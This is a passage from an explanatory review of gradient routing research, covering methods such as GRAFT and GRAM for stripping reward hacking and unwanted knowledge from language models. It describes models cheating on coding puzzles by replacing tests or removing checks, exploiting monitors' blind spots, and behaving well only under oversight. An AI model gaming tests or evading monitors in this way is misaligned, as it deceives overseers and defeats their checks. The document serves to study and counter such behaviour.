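1. The model attempts tasks in the target environment, where gaming is possible, with both adapters on.
2. It also makes some anchor attempts, usually in a separate environment, with only the kept adapter on.
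3. The monitor flags some of the target attempts. Their rewards stay the same.
4. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage. For the target attempts, it uses the average reward of the unflagged attempts in the group as the baseline, then divides by the standard deviation of the whole group's rewards.
5. It calculates a gradient for each adapter, using the weights in the table below.
6. A modified version of Adam, a standard optimiser, updates the adapters.

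| Attempt | Adapters on | Weight for the kept adapter | Weight for the removable adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, unflagged | Both | 1 | 1 |
| Target, flagged | Both | 0 | 2 |
| Anchor | Kept only | 1 | 0 |

After the last step, the developer deletes the removable adapter.

Flagged attempts get double weight because only one adapter learns from them. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged cheats at about half the normal speed and unflagged ones at full speed. The monitor would then work like a reward penalty, which GRAFT is meant to avoid. The factor of 2 assumes the adapters are the same size.

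As with filtering, the baseline leaves out flagged attempts, because cheats tend to earn high rewards. Suppose a group contains an honest success with reward 1, an honest failure with reward 0, and two flagged cheats with reward 1.5 each. The average over the whole group is 1, so before division by the standard deviation, the success would have an advantage of 0 and the failure −1. The kept adapter learns only from the two honest attempts, so it would learn to avoid the failure but not to repeat the success. Using the average over the unflagged attempts, 0.5, gives the success +0.5 and the failure −0.5. On average, changing the baseline makes almost no difference to what the policy learns, but Ward and colleagues found that it made the kept adapter more stable when used alone.

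Adam needs changing because it divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the usual size of that parameter's gradients, which would cancel the effect of the weights in the table. Suppose every attempt contributes a gradient of 1 to some parameter in each adapter, and the monitor flags 90% of attempts. Leaving out the anchor attempts, the average routed gradient is 0.1 for the kept parameter and 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.9 for the removable one. Ordinary Adam would rescale both to about 1, so the kept adapter would learn from a few unflagged attempts as quickly as if the whole batch were unflagged.

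GRAFT therefore takes the direction of the update from the routed gradient and the scale from the gradient as it would have been without routing:

m ← β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × routed gradient

v ← β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × (unrouted gradient)²

size of update = learning rate × m / √v

Here β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the running averages change. In the example, the unrouted gradient is 1, so the updates stay in proportion at 0.1 and 1.9. They add up to 2, as they would for two adapters without routing.

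Mistaken flags do a different kind of harm than they do under a reward penalty. If the monitor flags an honest solution, the solution keeps its full reward, so the model doesn't learn to avoid similar work. But only the removable adapter learns from the solution, and the developer deletes what it learned. A monitor that often flags honest work would therefore waste a lot of training.

### Anchor updates

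In ordinary GRAFT steps both adapters are on, so training never directly improves the kept adapter on its own, which is what the developer will use. The kept adapter might come to depend on the removable one, or the removable adapter might learn skills that the kept one needs. Cloud and colleagues warned in 2024 that deleting part of a policy doesn't generally leave a policy that behaves coherently. Anchor updates address this problem by training the kept adapter alone, as Selective Gradient Masking does with trusted data.

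Ideally, anchor attempts come from an environment where gaming is impossible. If the kept adapter could earn more reward by cheating there, training would reinforce the cheating in the parameters the developer plans to keep. When training the 8-billion-parameter model on the Countdown-Code puzzles, Ward and colleagues used ordinary programming problems as the anchor environment, with 64 anchor attempts for every 1,024 target attempts.

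A clean environment can be hard to find. For six toy tasks with a much smaller model, the researchers used the same environment for anchor and target attempts, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for flagged anchor attempts. This trains the kept adapter against the monitor, so the monitor's blind spot could become a problem again. However, only 128 of every 640 attempts were anchors. Developers can change this share, and with no target attempts, the method becomes ordinary training with a reward penalty.

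Supervised training can tolerate some gaming in the anchor data because the dataset is fixed, so a cheat the model learns does not add more cheats to the data. In an experiment with coding transcripts, Ward and colleagues used a random 1% of the unlabelled examples as anchors, although about 44% of those examples contained gaming.

Anchor updates made no significant difference on the Countdown-Code puzzles, where models solved 77.8% of problems without them and 79.2% with them. Ward and colleagues suspect the updates would matter more in longer training. In the toy tasks, however, leaving them out reduced performance to almost zero in two cases and to below the untrained model's level in a third.

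Ward and colleagues estimate that, with efficient code, learning from one attempt with routing takes about as much computation as ordinary adapter training with the same number of parameters. A simple implementation would need separate forward passes for each kind of example.

### Routing in the three-action example

Routing can be added to the three-action policy by giving each action a kept score and a removable score, which add up to its logit. The removable scores start at zero, and the policy starts with the same probabilities as before (0.90, 0.08 and 0.02). The table shows the average push on each score in the first step, using GRAFT's weights and baseline but no anchor updates or division by the standard deviation.

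| Action | Kept score | Removable score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.0098 | −0.0802 | −0.0900 |
| Flagged cheat | 0 | +0.0720 | +0.0720 |
| Unflagged cheat | +0.0098 | +0.0082 | +0.0180 |

The kept scores get exactly the updates that filtering would give them, so at first routing offers no more protection than filtering. Together, the kept and removable scores get twice the update that one set would get with no remedy, which is the same total that two sets would get without routing. The combined policy therefore learns to cheat as if there were no monitor.

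The advantage over filtering comes later, because the combined policy soon produces mostly the flagged cheat. That cheat starts four times as common as the unflagged one, so training reinforces it more often and the gap widens. After about 60 steps at a learning rate of 1, the flagged cheat has a probability of about 0.98 and the other two options have about 0.01 each. The push on the kept score for the unflagged cheat first rises to about 0.02, while both cheats are becoming more common, then falls to 0.0025 because the policy now produces the unflagged cheat in only about 1% of attempts.

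If the developer deleted the removable scores at this point, the remaining policy would be honest about 83% of the time, use the flagged cheat 12% of the time, and use the unflagged one 5% of the time. This is worse than the starting policy, but 60 steps of filtering at the same learning rate would make the unflagged cheat about as common as the honest answer. Routing does better because a model that already gets a high reward from a flagged cheat gains less from discovering others. Ward and colleagues call this effect preempting exploration. It can't help in supervised training, where the model doesn't choose its own examples.

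The same effect can prevent the model from learning honest behaviour, because the combined policy now gives honest answers only 1% of the time. In groups of 16 attempts, only about 4% would contain two or more unflagged attempts. A single unflagged attempt sets its own baseline, so its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Ward and colleagues saw an extreme case in a toy task where the model could earn reward by copying a list instead of sorting it. In a version where the model didn't distinguish the prompts that rewarded copying from those that didn't, it copied every time and never learned to sort. A reward penalty did slightly better there, because it made sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

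The other effect that might make routing work is absorption, which a table of separate actions can't show because the actions share no features. In a neural network, two cheats might both depend on a feature such as recognising that the test file can be edited. Cloud and colleagues propose that training on flagged cheats builds such features in the removable parameters, which then also respond to related unflagged cheats. The model's prediction error on those unflagged cheats would be smaller, leaving less for the kept parameters to learn. The evidence for absorption is suggestive but mixed, and absorption would not help with an unflagged cheat that has little in common with the flagged ones.

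## Partly labelled data: filtering and routing compared

Absorption matters most when labels cover only some of what a developer wants to remove. To study this, researchers take a dataset whose true labels they know, hide some of the labels, and compare filtering with routing. The main experiments use supervised training to remove knowledge rather than gaming. The unwanted material is stories about trees, Spanish text, or biology articles, and the researchers measure how badly the model predicts such text afterwards. These experiments give little direct evidence about whether a model will stop cheating. But they isolate the labelling problem, because the dataset is fixed and the model can't respond to the labels by producing new kinds of unwanted example.

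### Absorption as a causal claim

Cloud and colleagues propose that absorption occurs because routed examples build features in the removable parameters, and these features reduce the error on similar unlabelled examples, so the kept parameters learn less from those examples.

A model with two parameters is enough to show the last step. Let its prediction be k + r, where k is kept and r is removable, and let both start at zero. The correct prediction for every unwanted example is 1. A labelled example updates only r, while an unlabelled one updates both equally, in proportion to the remaining error. If a share s of the unwanted examples have labels, k moves 1 − s times as fast as r. Training stops when k + r = 1, which leaves

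k = (1 − s) / (2 − s)

Filtering discards the labelled examples and trains k alone on the others until it reaches 1.

| Share labelled | k after filtering | k after routing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.17 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.05 |

A filter that misses 5% of the examples only slows the learning down here, so with enough training it is as bad as no filter.

With no labels, routing still halves k, but this is because the two parameters share whatever they learn, not because of absorption. Deleting r would therefore remove half of any useful skill too, which is why the designs in the previous section also train the kept parameters alone.

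The example also shows where absorption should fail. Suppose the unlabelled examples are of a different kind and depend on their own pair of parameters. Then k for that kind stays at 0.5 however many examples of the first kind are labelled. Absorption should therefore help a great deal when labels are missing at random, but not at all when the unlabelled examples have nothing in common with the labelled ones.

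### Stories about trees

Cloud and colleagues tested this with their 28-million-parameter story model. About 80,000 of its 400,000 training stories mentioned trees, forests or woodland. The researchers varied the share of these they labelled and treated the unlabelled ones as ordinary stories. With half of them labelled, filtering would leave about 40,000 tree stories in the training data.

They compared routing with filtering and two other methods. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) further trains a finished model so that its internal activations on labelled tree stories become meaningless while those on other stories stay the same. DEMix gives each block two separate MLPs, or experts. The first processes only labelled tree stories, and the second processes everything else. The researchers delete the first expert after training.

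Whenever some labels were missing, routing raised the loss on tree stories more than any other method, including filtering. With every tree story labelled, RMU produced the highest loss at first, but filtering was the most robust to brief retraining on tree stories.

The damage that routing did to ordinary stories grew with the amount of data routed. In samples from larger runs, a model trained on perfectly filtered data was given an opening about a big oak tree. It wrote a fairly fluent story in which the oak was a character called Bob who went shopping for thread, apparently because the model had never learned what an oak was. The routed model wrote broken sentences for the same opening, and it also dropped words from a story about a girl who helps a boy find a toy. Some of its higher loss on tree stories is therefore probably due to general damage rather than missing knowledge.

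### Routing only a few words

Labels can also be narrow, covering only one recognisable part of a subject. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters on about 13 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web text, plus some virology text. They routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome", "vaccine" and "PCR", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight blocks.

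After deleting those neurons, they repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text. They then trained it on two virology documents for 20 steps to test whether the knowledge returned quickly, and recorded the lowest loss reached.

| Text | Loss before deletion | Rise after deletion | Rise after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Virology without the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 1.638 | 0.171 |
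| General web text | 2.925 | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Deletion at first hurt performance on general text more than on virology, and this reversed only after the repair. The rise of 0.182 in virology loss means that the model typically gave the correct next token about 17% less probability than before, compared with 3% less on general text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the result, so the effect extended to words that nobody had labelled.

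The negative mask that complicated the story experiment can't explain this result, because the mask here was almost exactly zero. However, routing wasn't compared with filtering in this setting.

A related test supports the first step of absorption more directly. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the single word "California" to one of the numbers that the blocks pass to each other. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento. Changing that number while the model generated text made it write about California.

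### Removing Spanish

Shilov and colleagues ran a more controlled version with their method, which masks parameters instead of activations. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on about 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories, in English and in Spanish translation, and tried to remove the Spanish. They then moved varying shares of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled data.

Deleting parameters can make a model assign unreasonably low probabilities to Spanish words, which would raise its loss without showing that it could not model Spanish. To correct for this, the researchers adjusted the overall probability of each token before comparing methods.

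Filtering became much less effective when even a small share of the Spanish was unlabelled, because the filtered model then became much better at predicting Spanish. The routed model's Spanish improved more slowly as the unlabelled share grew, and it remained worse than the filtered model's at every rate tested. With 1% unlabelled, the routed model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. It was also worse at English than the filtered model, at about the level the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training.

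The researchers also varied how often the labels wrongly flagged English. Routing's advantage over filtering in removing Spanish was largest when the labels caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. Its disadvantage in English was largest when the labels were accurate, which is also when filtering works well. A developer with a very good classifier therefore loses the most English performance by choosing routing, for the least improvement in removing Spanish.

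### Leakage and model size

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much the kept parameters learned from unlabelled Spanish. They trained ordinary models on all the English and different amounts of Spanish, then found how much Spanish an ordinary model needed to match the routed model's loss:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in the routed run

In one run, 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

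Leakage fell as model size increased across four models, from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The removable parts had 64 neurons per block in every model, so their share of the MLP neurons shrank from an eighth in the smallest model to a thirty-second in the largest. The researchers also gave larger models more training data, so the trend may not be due to size alone.

The leakage figures may also be too low. For this measurement, Shilov and colleagues left out the correction for extremely low probabilities to avoid tuning it for each model size. If deletion made Spanish words artificially improbable, the routed model would seem to have learned less Spanish than it had.

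If the trend continued in much larger models, it would be a strong argument for routing. Shilov and colleagues contrast this trend with research on data poisoning, which found that the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. A filter would then have to miss an ever smaller share of the data to give the same protection.

### Biology in Wikipedia

Because real classifiers don't miss examples at random, Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to label biology articles for their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model. These articles made up 3.7% of the text. An article labelled as medicine or chemistry can still contain a lot of biology. They compared routing with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a broad one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

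The table expresses each model's loss as the share of ordinary training that would produce the same loss. A good method has a low figure for biology and high figures for everything else.

| Subject | Narrow filter | Broad filter | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Related subjects | 93% | 33% | 62% |
| General knowledge | 110% | 115% | 95% |

Routing removed the most knowledge of biology and preserved more knowledge of related subjects than the broad filter did. Shilov and colleagues also compared the models during training and found that, at any given level of general knowledge, the routed model had less knowledge of biology than either filtered one. They got similar results when they removed articles on the military and warfare instead.

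Both filters beat ordinary training on general knowledge, because the compute saved on discarded articles went into more training on the rest. The routed model did slightly worse than ordinary training. All three methods removed nearly all the biology knowledge by this measure, and the narrow filter did so with hardly any damage to related subjects. Based on this experiment, many developers would reasonably choose the narrow filter. Shilov and colleagues respond that larger models learn more from each example, so the little that a filter misses could matter more to them.

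### Larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They wanted one model whose knowledge of sensitive subjects a developer could switch on for some users and off for others. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), gives every block a small removable MLP for each subject. Labelled text always updates the module for its subject, but updates the rest of the model only some of the time.

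The researchers' main model had 800 million parameters and trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the Lisp programming language. They compared GRAM with filtering and with LoRA adapters, which they trained on the labelled subjects after training the underlying model on everything else. With complete labels, the three methods performed about equally well.

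The researchers then removed the labels from half of all the data. On unlabelled text, GRAM used every module and updated the whole model, while filtering and LoRA treated the text as general. As in the Wikipedia table, each score is the share of ordinary training that would give the same loss. On the subjects the researchers had tried to remove, GRAM scored 60%, and filtering and LoRA both scored 85%.

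General language skill accounts for much of a 60% score on a removed subject, so such a score doesn't mean that the model kept 60% of its specialised knowledge. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, a model that had never seen stories on a given topic still scored 78% on them on average.

Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. For every kind of model, larger versions fell further behind an unfiltered model of the same size on the removed subjects, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. They note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms. Each result at 2 and 5 billion parameters came from a single run.

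These runs used complete labels. They show that routing can work as well as filtering in models about 80 times the size of Shilov and colleagues' largest bilingual one, but they don't show whether leakage from unlabelled examples keeps falling as models grow. The study's only result with partly labelled data is from an 800-million-parameter model.

### How good the evidence for absorption is

In the experiments, routing consistently removes more than filtering does when labels are missing. It is less certain that absorption is the reason, because dividing the learning between two sets of parameters would help even without absorption.

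Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. They took a trained bilingual model, turned off all masking, and measured how strongly English and Spanish text would update each set of parameters, relative to the parameters' size. Spanish text updated the removable parameters much more strongly than English text did. This supports the second step, in which removable features respond to unlabelled examples.

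The evidence for the third step is weaker, because the kept parameters received only slightly larger updates from English than from the other language. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, but they did not measure direction. They also measured update sizes in a model trained with perfect labels, which may have separated the languages more cleanly than a model trained with many labels missing.

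Cloud and colleagues cite the failure of DEMix as evidence of absorption. Absorption requires the removable parameters to be active on unlabelled examples, because inactive parameters can't reduce the error on those examples. In DEMix, unlabelled tree stories go only to the other expert, so the tree expert is inactive on them. DEMix did badly whenever labels were missing, as expected if absorption is real. Deleting the tree expert improved the model's predictions of tree stories.

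But DEMix has another weakness that could explain this. Its tree expert trained only on labelled tree stories, so it had far less data to learn basic language from. Roland and colleagues blame this imbalance for DEMix's poor results in their own story experiment, where it scored only 25% on general stories even with complete labels. Because DEMix did so badly with complete labels, it is a poor test of what happens when some labels are missing.

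The LoRA result is better evidence for absorption than the DEMix result, because LoRA had no general weakness that could explain it. Like GRAM, LoRA stores what it learns from labelled text in removable parameters, and it matched GRAM when the labels were complete. But its adapters were not used when the main model learned from unlabelled text, so they could not absorb anything from it. With half the labels missing, LoRA did no better than filtering, as absorption predicts.

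The comparison is still confounded, because GRAM also trains its modules on unlabelled text and could gain something just from dividing the learning. Roland and colleagues offer absorption as their explanation for the result but say it needs direct investigation. One direct test would be to train twice on the same unlabelled examples, first with removable parameters already trained on labelled examples and then with untrained ones, and compare how much the kept parameters learn. If absorption is real, they should learn less in the first run.

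### What filtering can do

Filtering is simpler than routing and has worked in a more realistic setting. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a 2025 study from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. A small language model fine-tuned to recognise such content scored every document, and the researchers discarded those that scored above a threshold.

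Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. The researchers found no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, code, mathematics or prose at that threshold. The remaining advantage could be because the filter missed documents or because ordinary science helps with the questions. The researchers didn't separate these two explanations.

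The classifiers were hard to judge in advance. Chen and colleagues had no real labelled documents, so they tested several classifiers on documents written by a language model. The best was a large model that followed written instructions, with an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the small fine-tuned one. But when they used the large model to check what the small one had flagged, the filter stopped working, and accuracy on the dangerous questions rose slightly. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

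A developer can catch more harmful text by lowering the classifier's threshold, but this also discards more harmless text. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology, built by O'Brien and colleagues in 2025, that caught 98% of the relevant documents. Only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data.

Routing has the same drawback, because the developer also deletes what the model learned from wrongly flagged documents. But with routing, a developer can accept lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms if the removable parameters absorb much of what the classifier misses. If the classifier is already good enough, filtering achieves the same result with less compute and less damage to the model.

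### From knowledge to gaming

Missing labels hurt filtering more than routing, which is the most useful result for dealing with gaming. This difference should matter when people have reviewed only a random sample of a fixed dataset, because they will have labelled some examples of each common kind of cheating and missed others.

It is harder to draw conclusions about blind spots. In the tree, Spanish and GRAM experiments, the missing labels were random. The Wikipedia and virology experiments come closer to a blind spot, because whole categories of relevant text had no label. But medical articles share a lot of vocabulary and facts with biology articles, and two ways of cheating on a programming task might have much less in common. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as a question for future research.

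Removing gaming also differs from removing knowledge because the model must keep the skills that gaming uses. A model without Spanish can still write English, but a model that has stopped cheating on programming tasks must still be able to program, and replacing a test function takes the same knowledge of Python as writing an honest one. The goal is to change when the model replaces test functions, so loss on gaming transcripts would be a poor measure of success. The damage that routing did to ordinary text could also matter more in a program, which one wrong token can break.

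Ward and colleagues ran a supervised experiment using the coding transcripts described earlier, with labels on only a random 20% of the gaming examples. They used GRAFT to train Qwen3-32B to imitate the transcripts. After they deleted the removable adapter, the model never gamed the tasks, even when prompts encouraged it to, and it solved as many as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. This suggests that routing can tolerate missing labels for behaviour as well as knowledge, at least when the labels are missing at random and the model isn't generating its own training examples.

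## Reinforcement learning with a monitor that misses some cheating

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training examples, so a kind of cheating that the monitor misses can become more common as training goes on. Researchers compared routing against penalties and filtering under these conditions, using a small grid game in 2024 and language models in 2026.

### A grid with a diamond and a ghost

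Cloud and colleagues built a game on a five-by-five grid. Each episode starts with an agent, a diamond and a ghost on random squares. It ends when the agent reaches the diamond or the ghost, or after 32 moves. The designer wants the agent to go to the diamond. The true reward is 1 for the diamond, −1 for the ghost and 0 for neither, discounted by 3% per move so that shorter routes to the diamond score higher.

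The training code can only sometimes distinguish the diamond from the ghost. In each episode, the game puts each of their squares under oversight with a fixed probability. If the agent ends on a square without oversight, the code records only that it reached either the diamond or the ghost. The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it could learn to avoid ghosts only on those squares.

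The researchers compared three ways to train the agent. The penalised agent earned 1 for reaching either square, but lost 1 if it reached a ghost under oversight. Filtering discarded every episode that ended on a square without oversight and gave the correct reward in the rest.

With routing, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching either square, even if it reached a ghost under oversight. Its network contained two smaller networks, or experts, one meant for each target, and a gate that set how much each contributed. When the agent reached a square under oversight, the code updated only the matching expert and trained the gate to favour it. Other episodes updated both experts. After training, the researchers set the gate so that only the diamond expert was active.

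The penalised agent learned to avoid ghosts that were under oversight and otherwise to go to the nearer square. This was close to the best strategy for the reward it received. Filtering failed for a different reason. On grids where neither square was under oversight, filtering left only episodes in which the agent reached nothing, so the agent never learned from a success there. These grids make up 98% of the total at 1% oversight and 81% at 10%. Below 40% oversight, filtering never taught the agent to take the shortest route to the diamond, however long training lasted.

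Routing did better than both other methods when oversight was low. It had some success even at 1% oversight, and at 5% it matched the other methods' results with six times as much. This comparison overstates how well the penalised agent did, because its improvement at higher levels came largely from more of the test grids having oversight.

The researchers also tried an idealised filter that could see every outcome and kept a random share of episodes. At 10% oversight, the filter needed three to four times as many training steps as routing to reach the same performance, but its average return eventually exceeded routing's by about 0.2. The diamond expert rarely headed for a ghost, but it would walk into one on the shortest route to the diamond, because removing the part of the network that sought ghosts had not trained the rest to avoid them.

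A simpler method than routing is to test the penalised agent during training on held-back episodes with oversight, and keep the version that does best. *Interpreting Gradient Routing's Scalable Oversight Experiment* (2026), a forum post, reproduces the game and finds that this method mostly matches routing, though it does slightly worse at 1% oversight. It helps because the penalised agent's true performance rises early in training and falls later, as the agent learns to exploit the missing oversight. The method only works if the held-back episodes resemble the ones the agent will meet later. An agent that behaves well only under oversight could also pass the test, unless the developer hid the oversight markers from it.

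The post also disputes Cloud and colleagues' description of the experiment as a test of scalable oversight. It reserves that term for methods such as debate, which help people judge work they could not judge alone. The grid game instead tests how well each method uses a few perfectly reliable labels. The post calls this sparse supervision, or semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

This objection also limits what we can learn about cheating from the game. The game's labels are always correct, are missing only at random, and identify good outcomes as well as bad ones. A monitor usually flags only suspected cheating, so an unflagged attempt may be honest or a cheat that the monitor missed.

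### Countdown-Code with one flagged cheat

Ward and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on the Countdown-Code puzzles using GRAFT, their two-adapter version of routing. They first fine-tuned the model on the same contaminated solutions that Khalifa and colleagues had used. Every method started from this fine-tuned model, which cheated in 4.7% of attempts.

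The model cheated in three main ways. It replaced the test with one that always passes (2.0% of attempts), removed the check that each number appears exactly once (1.6%), or swapped the puzzle for an easier one (0.8%). The monitor flagged every replaced test and nothing else, so its recall was about 43% at the start of training.

Without any remedy, the model learned to replace the test in most attempts. Two of the three runs collapsed, and on average the trained models were much worse at solving puzzles honestly than the starting model.

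With a penalty on flagged attempts, the model stopped replacing tests but removed the number check in about 26% of attempts. The monitor never caught this second cheat, so its recall fell to zero and the size of the penalty made little difference, as expected from the earlier arithmetic.

With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. After the researchers deleted the removable adapter, the model cheated in 1.6% of attempts, averaged over eight runs. The two unflagged kinds of cheating never became common during training and were no more frequent afterwards than in the starting model. The original model was frozen, so the drop below 4.7% must have come from the kept adapter, which had presumably learned to favour honest solutions.

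Deleting an adapter did not by itself eliminate cheating. When Ward and colleagues trained both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time. When they trained a model only on the ordinary programming problems that served as anchors, it did not learn to cheat, but it improved only slightly at the puzzles.

The size of GRAFT's improvement depends on the measure. Ward and colleagues report a gain of about 16 percentage points over the starting model in "clean environment solve rate", measured on a version of the puzzles without the editable files, where cheating is impossible. The best of the other methods matched this gain. Elsewhere they report "task performance" of 79.2% for GRAFT and 60.2% for the starting model, a gain of 19 points, but they do not define that measure. It may be the share of honest solutions on the original puzzles. The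 16-point figure is safer to quote because its meaning is clear.

Routing had less of an advantage in a second version of the experiment. On half of the puzzles, the prompt told the model that it could edit only the answer, and the reward ignored any other changes. The model could therefore keep practising honest solutions on those puzzles, even if it always cheated on the rest. All the methods reached about the same honest solve rate. GRAFT still led to less cheating than most of them, but inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour only during training, did equally well.

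Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which a penalty pushes the model into undetected cheating. The Countdown-Code result shows that routing can succeed where a penalty fails, but they did not measure how often penalties fail this way in practice. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, better monitors made penalties work well on some tasks.

### Six small tasks with different blind spots

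The researchers repeated the comparison on six toy tasks with SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters. The last column of the table gives the monitor's recall before training, calculated from their published gaming rates.

| Task | How the model can game it | What the monitor misses | Initial recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeating it several times | Repeats with other words in between | about 33% |
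| Add two numbers | Filler words such as "indeed" | Fillers without "indeed" | 81% |
| Sort a list | Copying it unsorted | Copies with commas or other additions | 30% |
| Questions about objects | The same filler words | Answers whose only filler is "indeed" | 20% |
| Questions about cities | The same filler words | Fillers without "indeed" | 59% |
| Questions with a persona | Flattering words such as "lovely" | Flattery without "beautiful" | 33% |

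Gaming earned extra reward on only half of the prompts in each task. In the cities task, for example, filler words raised the reward only for cities in the Americas. The model could learn to recognise these prompts from superficial differences.

With no remedy, the models learned both flagged and unflagged forms of gaming. With a penalty or a filter, they gamed almost entirely in unflagged ways. With GRAFT, the combined model gamed freely and did not learn to distinguish gaming the monitor could catch from gaming it could not. Deleting the removable adapter reduced gaming to a lower level than any other method tested, and the models were still better at the honest tasks than before training.

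In these runs, GRAFT also penalised flagged anchor attempts. In another test, Ward and colleagues needed no penalty because they used as anchors the prompts where gaming earned no extra reward. The deployed model then did not game at all, even with 16 times as many ordinary attempts as anchor attempts. A reward penalty did not eliminate gaming in five of the six tasks, even when half the attempts came from those prompts.

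That second test is good evidence that the kept adapter can go through training with a lot of gaming without learning to game. It is weaker evidence that routing improves honest performance, because training on the safe prompts alone often gave better results. A developer who had enough safe prompts of the right kind would not need routing.

In some of the toy runs, the deployed model's gaming rate fell only after the combined model's reward had levelled off. A developer who stopped training when the reward stopped rising could therefore deploy a model that still games. The published results come from longer runs, which use more compute.

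### Lowering recall further

The monitors in these tasks caught every cheat outside their blind spots. Ward and colleagues then varied their reliability by having them flag each detectable cheat with a probability of 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1, without changing the blind spots. In the objects task, the monitor initially caught about a fifth of gaming, so at the lowest probability it would flag only about 2%.

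GRAFT led to less gaming than a penalty at every level of recall, and often reduced gaming a great deal even when recall was 0.1. But it often did worse at the honest task.

The penalty was probably too weak for a fair comparison at the lowest recall levels. The researchers fixed it at 2, so with a detection probability of 0.1 the average deduction for a detectable cheat was only 0.2. Filler words can earn up to 0.3 and flattery up to 0.9, so using them could still increase the model's total reward. A larger penalty would have outweighed the reward from detectable gaming, but it would also have pushed the model further towards the blind spot. The sweep shows that routing tolerates very low recall better than a fixed penalty does, but not how routing compares with the best penalty at each level.

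### Preempted exploration

Ward and colleagues attribute the Countdown-Code result to preempted exploration, in which rewarding a flagged cheat leaves the model little incentive to explore other cheats.

Suppose an honest attempt at a hard puzzle succeeds one time in ten, and any cheat always succeeds. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a penalty has already eliminated the flagged cheat, the model's mean reward is about 0.1. An unflagged cheat then has an advantage of about 0.9, so training strongly reinforces it.

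With routing, the flagged cheat keeps its reward. If the model uses it in nine attempts out of ten and tries honestly in the tenth, its mean reward is 0.91. An unflagged cheat now has an advantage of only 0.09, so the combined model has a tenth of the incentive to adopt it. (GRAFT's different baseline hardly changes this on average.)

An unflagged cheat still updates the kept adapter when it appears, and the update can be large. The protection comes from such cheats being rare, which depends on the flagged cheat being easy to find and earning at least as much reward as the others. In Countdown-Code, replacing the test works on every puzzle and was already the most common cheat in the starting model.

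Preempted exploration cannot explain all the results. In some of the toy tasks, the combined model kept producing unflagged cheats throughout training, yet the deployed model did not cheat. Preempted exploration also cannot explain the results from supervised training.

Ward and colleagues suggest two other mechanisms: absorption, and the possibility that training on flagged cheats also makes the combined model more likely to produce unflagged ones. Each unflagged cheat would then be less surprising and cause a smaller update, which should help in supervised training. In reinforcement learning it could also do harm, because the model would produce more of these cheats, and many small updates can add up to more than a few large ones.

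The evidence for either mechanism is limited. Shilov and colleagues found a strong separation in gradient sizes between removable and kept parameters, but Ward and colleagues did not find such a strong separation in exploratory tests on toy tasks.

Some of the toy results may have a simpler explanation than generalisation. Each different filler word adds 0.1 to the reward, up to 0.3, so a model that already writes "actually" can get more reward by adding "indeed". The monitor for the objects task never flags "indeed" by itself, but it flags answers containing both words. The removable adapter therefore learns about "indeed" directly from flagged answers. This kind of blind spot is easier to deal with than one where the unflagged cheat never occurs alongside a flagged one.

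### Swapping the blind spot

Ward and colleagues also tested swapping which cheats the monitor catches and which it misses. GRAFT still mostly reduced gaming to zero in the cities and persona tasks, but in the addition task the deployed model gamed about 60% of the time.

The researchers attribute the difference to how much gaming remains detectable after the swap. In the addition task, about four-fifths of the initial gaming involved "indeed", which the swapped monitor could no longer detect by itself. This left few flagged cheats to train the removable adapter or to make the unflagged cheat less attractive.

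Initial recall cannot be the whole explanation, though. After the swap, the addition task has the same filler words and blind spot as the objects task, and its initial recall is also roughly a fifth, yet GRAFT succeeded in the objects task. The important difference may be what the models do later in training. Without a remedy, the model in the objects task came to use both "indeed" and "actually" often, which would give the monitor plenty to flag. The monitor would have had very little to flag in the addition task if the model there settled mainly on "indeed".

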